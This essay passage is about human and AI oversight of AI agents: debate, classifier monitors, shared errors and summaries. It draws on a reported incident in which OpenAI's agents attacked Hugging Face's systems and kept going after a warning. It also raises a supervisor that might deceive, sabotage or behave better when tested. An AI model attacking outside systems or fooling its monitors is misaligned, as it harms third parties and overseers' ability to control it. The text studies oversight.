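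The agents attacked because of their aims, and they continued for so long because OpenAI's monitoring was poor and its staff let the work continue after a warning. The volume of activity made the agents' aims harder to discover, but the staff could have halted the evaluation without knowing them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if they do not resolve it. The automatic pause is probably the more important change, since staff received the alert in June and let the work continue.

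### AI systems as supervisors

If people cannot read 34 years' worth of records, AI systems could do it for them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising systems that are more capable than the people responsible for them. An AI supervisor can summarise what agents have done or flag particular actions, as Anthropic's classifier does. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

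Like the machine-checking of proofs, these proposals rely on the fact that judging an answer can be easier than finding one. Suppose the factory manager must choose which of 30 machines to run tonight, subject to a long list of rules about power, staff and orders. There are over a billion combinations, and finding one that satisfies every rule may take a very long time. But if an AI system proposes a combination, she can check it against each rule on the list. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes proofs of this kind, in which the AI supplies its answer along with something that makes it easy to check.

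If the AI system reports that no combination works, it may have no short proof to show her. She can then ask a second system to find a combination that works. If the second system is equally capable, tries hard and fails, she has some reason to believe the first.

Debate can also narrow a long dispute to one small point. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. They compare their results at the halfway point. If those differ, the disagreement began in the first half, otherwise in the second. After ten rounds of halving, one step is left, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking it. In Irving and colleagues' mathematical version, the judge can solve only problems that a computer could solve reasonably quickly. But if both debaters argue as well as possible, they can convince her of the right answer to any problem that needs only a reasonable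 amount of memory, however long it would take to solve.

When two AI systems disagree about a company decision, such as whether to replace a payroll program, there is often no single step at which one of them went wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the systems cooperate to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. This should help more when the systems disagree about facts than when they disagree about how much risk the company should take.

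### Experiments with debate

Debate has made human judges more accurate in experiments, but not reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. If debate made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The human judges still got more than 40% of answers wrong, and AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve. The results give no evidence that the benefit carried over to related topics, although the paper reports that it did. Accuracy on those topics went from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0.

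An overseer more often has a single AI adviser than two opposing ones. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about texts they had not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the text, and 74% of the time after hearing from only one, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors made with a lone adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. A real AI adviser is presumably wrong less than half the time, so the advantage of debate may be smaller.

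Stronger systems are also harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a more capable system. Overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four as the other system became stronger. Larger models also produce work that is harder to criticise, although they are better critics themselves.

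None of these experiments involved agents working inside a company. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges that the evidence for debate is still mainly theoretical and that it is too early to rank debate against other methods of supervising agents in real use.

### Who checks the supervisor?

An obvious objection is that an AI supervisor needs supervision too:

1. People use an AI supervisor because they cannot check the agents' work themselves.
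2. The supervisor is also an AI system, so it can make mistakes or deceive them.
3. People cannot check the supervisor's work either, because it is as fast and as voluminous as the agents'.
4. They therefore need a second supervisor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end.

Step 3 is the weak point. People can check a supervisor by giving it cases whose answers they already know, so they don't have to repeat its work. If a supervisor catches all of 300 realistic dangerous commands chosen at random, its owner can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such commands. This is true however many commands the supervisor handles in an hour.

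Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test its classifier in this way. Apollo wrote attacks for the classifier to catch, including some that Anthropic never saw. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Such tests can miss dangers that none of the testers thought of, and a capable supervisor might recognise a test and behave better during it.

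A supervisor with known flaws may still be well worth having. Li and colleagues extend their example, in which each step is 95% reliable, to a run of 100 steps. Without checks, the chance that the run has no mistakes is about 0.6%. If a supervisor checks the work every 13 steps and corrects 99% of the stretches that contain mistakes, the chance that any check leaves a mistake uncorrected is at most about 3.8%. If it corrects only 89% of them, the same share as the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, the bound rises to about 36%. An organisation therefore has to measure how good its supervisor is before deciding how much work to leave to it.

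The regress can also end with evidence that does not come from any supervisor, such as the literature search that exposes an invented reference. Hugging Face had such evidence because its systems were attacked. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### Shared errors

Two supervisors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 10% if they make the same mistakes. In that case, the second supervisor provides reassurance without catching any more dangerous actions.

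In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding human review would have raised that number only to 943, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked. The testers therefore did worst on the commands for which the company most needed them, perhaps because the danger in those was harder to see.

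METR faced a more serious version of this problem because it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lying in its analysis but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it". Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

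Organisations can reduce shared errors by using models from different companies and giving them different evidence. This probably won't eliminate the errors, because the models learn from much of the same text. METR also used some evidence that did not depend on the model. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and checked its reconstructed timeline against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### What a summary leaves out

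METR's AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 28 hours to read, which is manageable but a large part of a six-day investigation. If the agents' records would take 34 years to read, a thousand pages would amount to about one word for every 2,400 in the records.

Because so much is left out, what the reports keep matters, and METR complains that they often failed to highlight the most important findings. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described a hostile act without making clear that it was malicious.

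A summary can cite the original passage for each claim, so that an overseer can check a few at random. METR tried this, but short passages were hard to interpret without the context around them. Narrower questions may work better. If an overseer asks whether any agent contacted a computer outside the company, she can check the answer against the network's own logs, which is harder to do with a long answer about whether the agents behaved well.

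METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' mistakes, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Without unreliable AI summaries, investigators of an incident this size may learn almost nothing about most of what happened.

### Acting on a supervisor's report

Suppose the programmer with ten agents receives an hourly report from an AI supervisor. At two o'clock the supervisor flags a command that would delete customers' records and holds it for her decision. She reads the command, sees the danger and stops the agent. She clearly controls what happens, because the report has shown her a command that she can understand and check for herself.

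The three o'clock report lists no problems, so the human overseer lets the agents continue. If the AI supervisor has overlooked a dangerous command, she does not control whether it runs, because the report and her decision would have been the same without it. She relies entirely on the supervisor to catch such commands.

Faas and colleagues draw on a distinction between overseers who form their own judgement and those whose judgement partly consists of what the system has told them. The second kind are less able to assess the system, and a programmer who reads only the hourly reports will probably become one of them.

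Liu and Xu would divide decisions by risk. An AI system could decide routine matters alone, a person would supervise decisions of moderate risk, and in the most dangerous cases a person would decide with the system's support. Anthropic similarly recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. However, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so such reviews are unlikely to be reliable unless they are rare and come with enough time and evidence to hold the reviewer's attention.

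The programmer can still control the whole arrangement. She chooses the supervisor, decides what it must flag, sets limits on the agents and can switch them all off. Li and colleagues argue that people must keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals, even if machines do all the routine checking. A ship's captain has similar control when he approves a firing rule before a battle.

But the captain will see whether the ship gets hit. The programmer needs a similar way to learn that her AI supervisor is failing, such as planted test cases, a log that the agents cannot alter, or complaints from customers. If she can learn of a failure only from the supervisor itself, she will never know when to use her authority to replace it.
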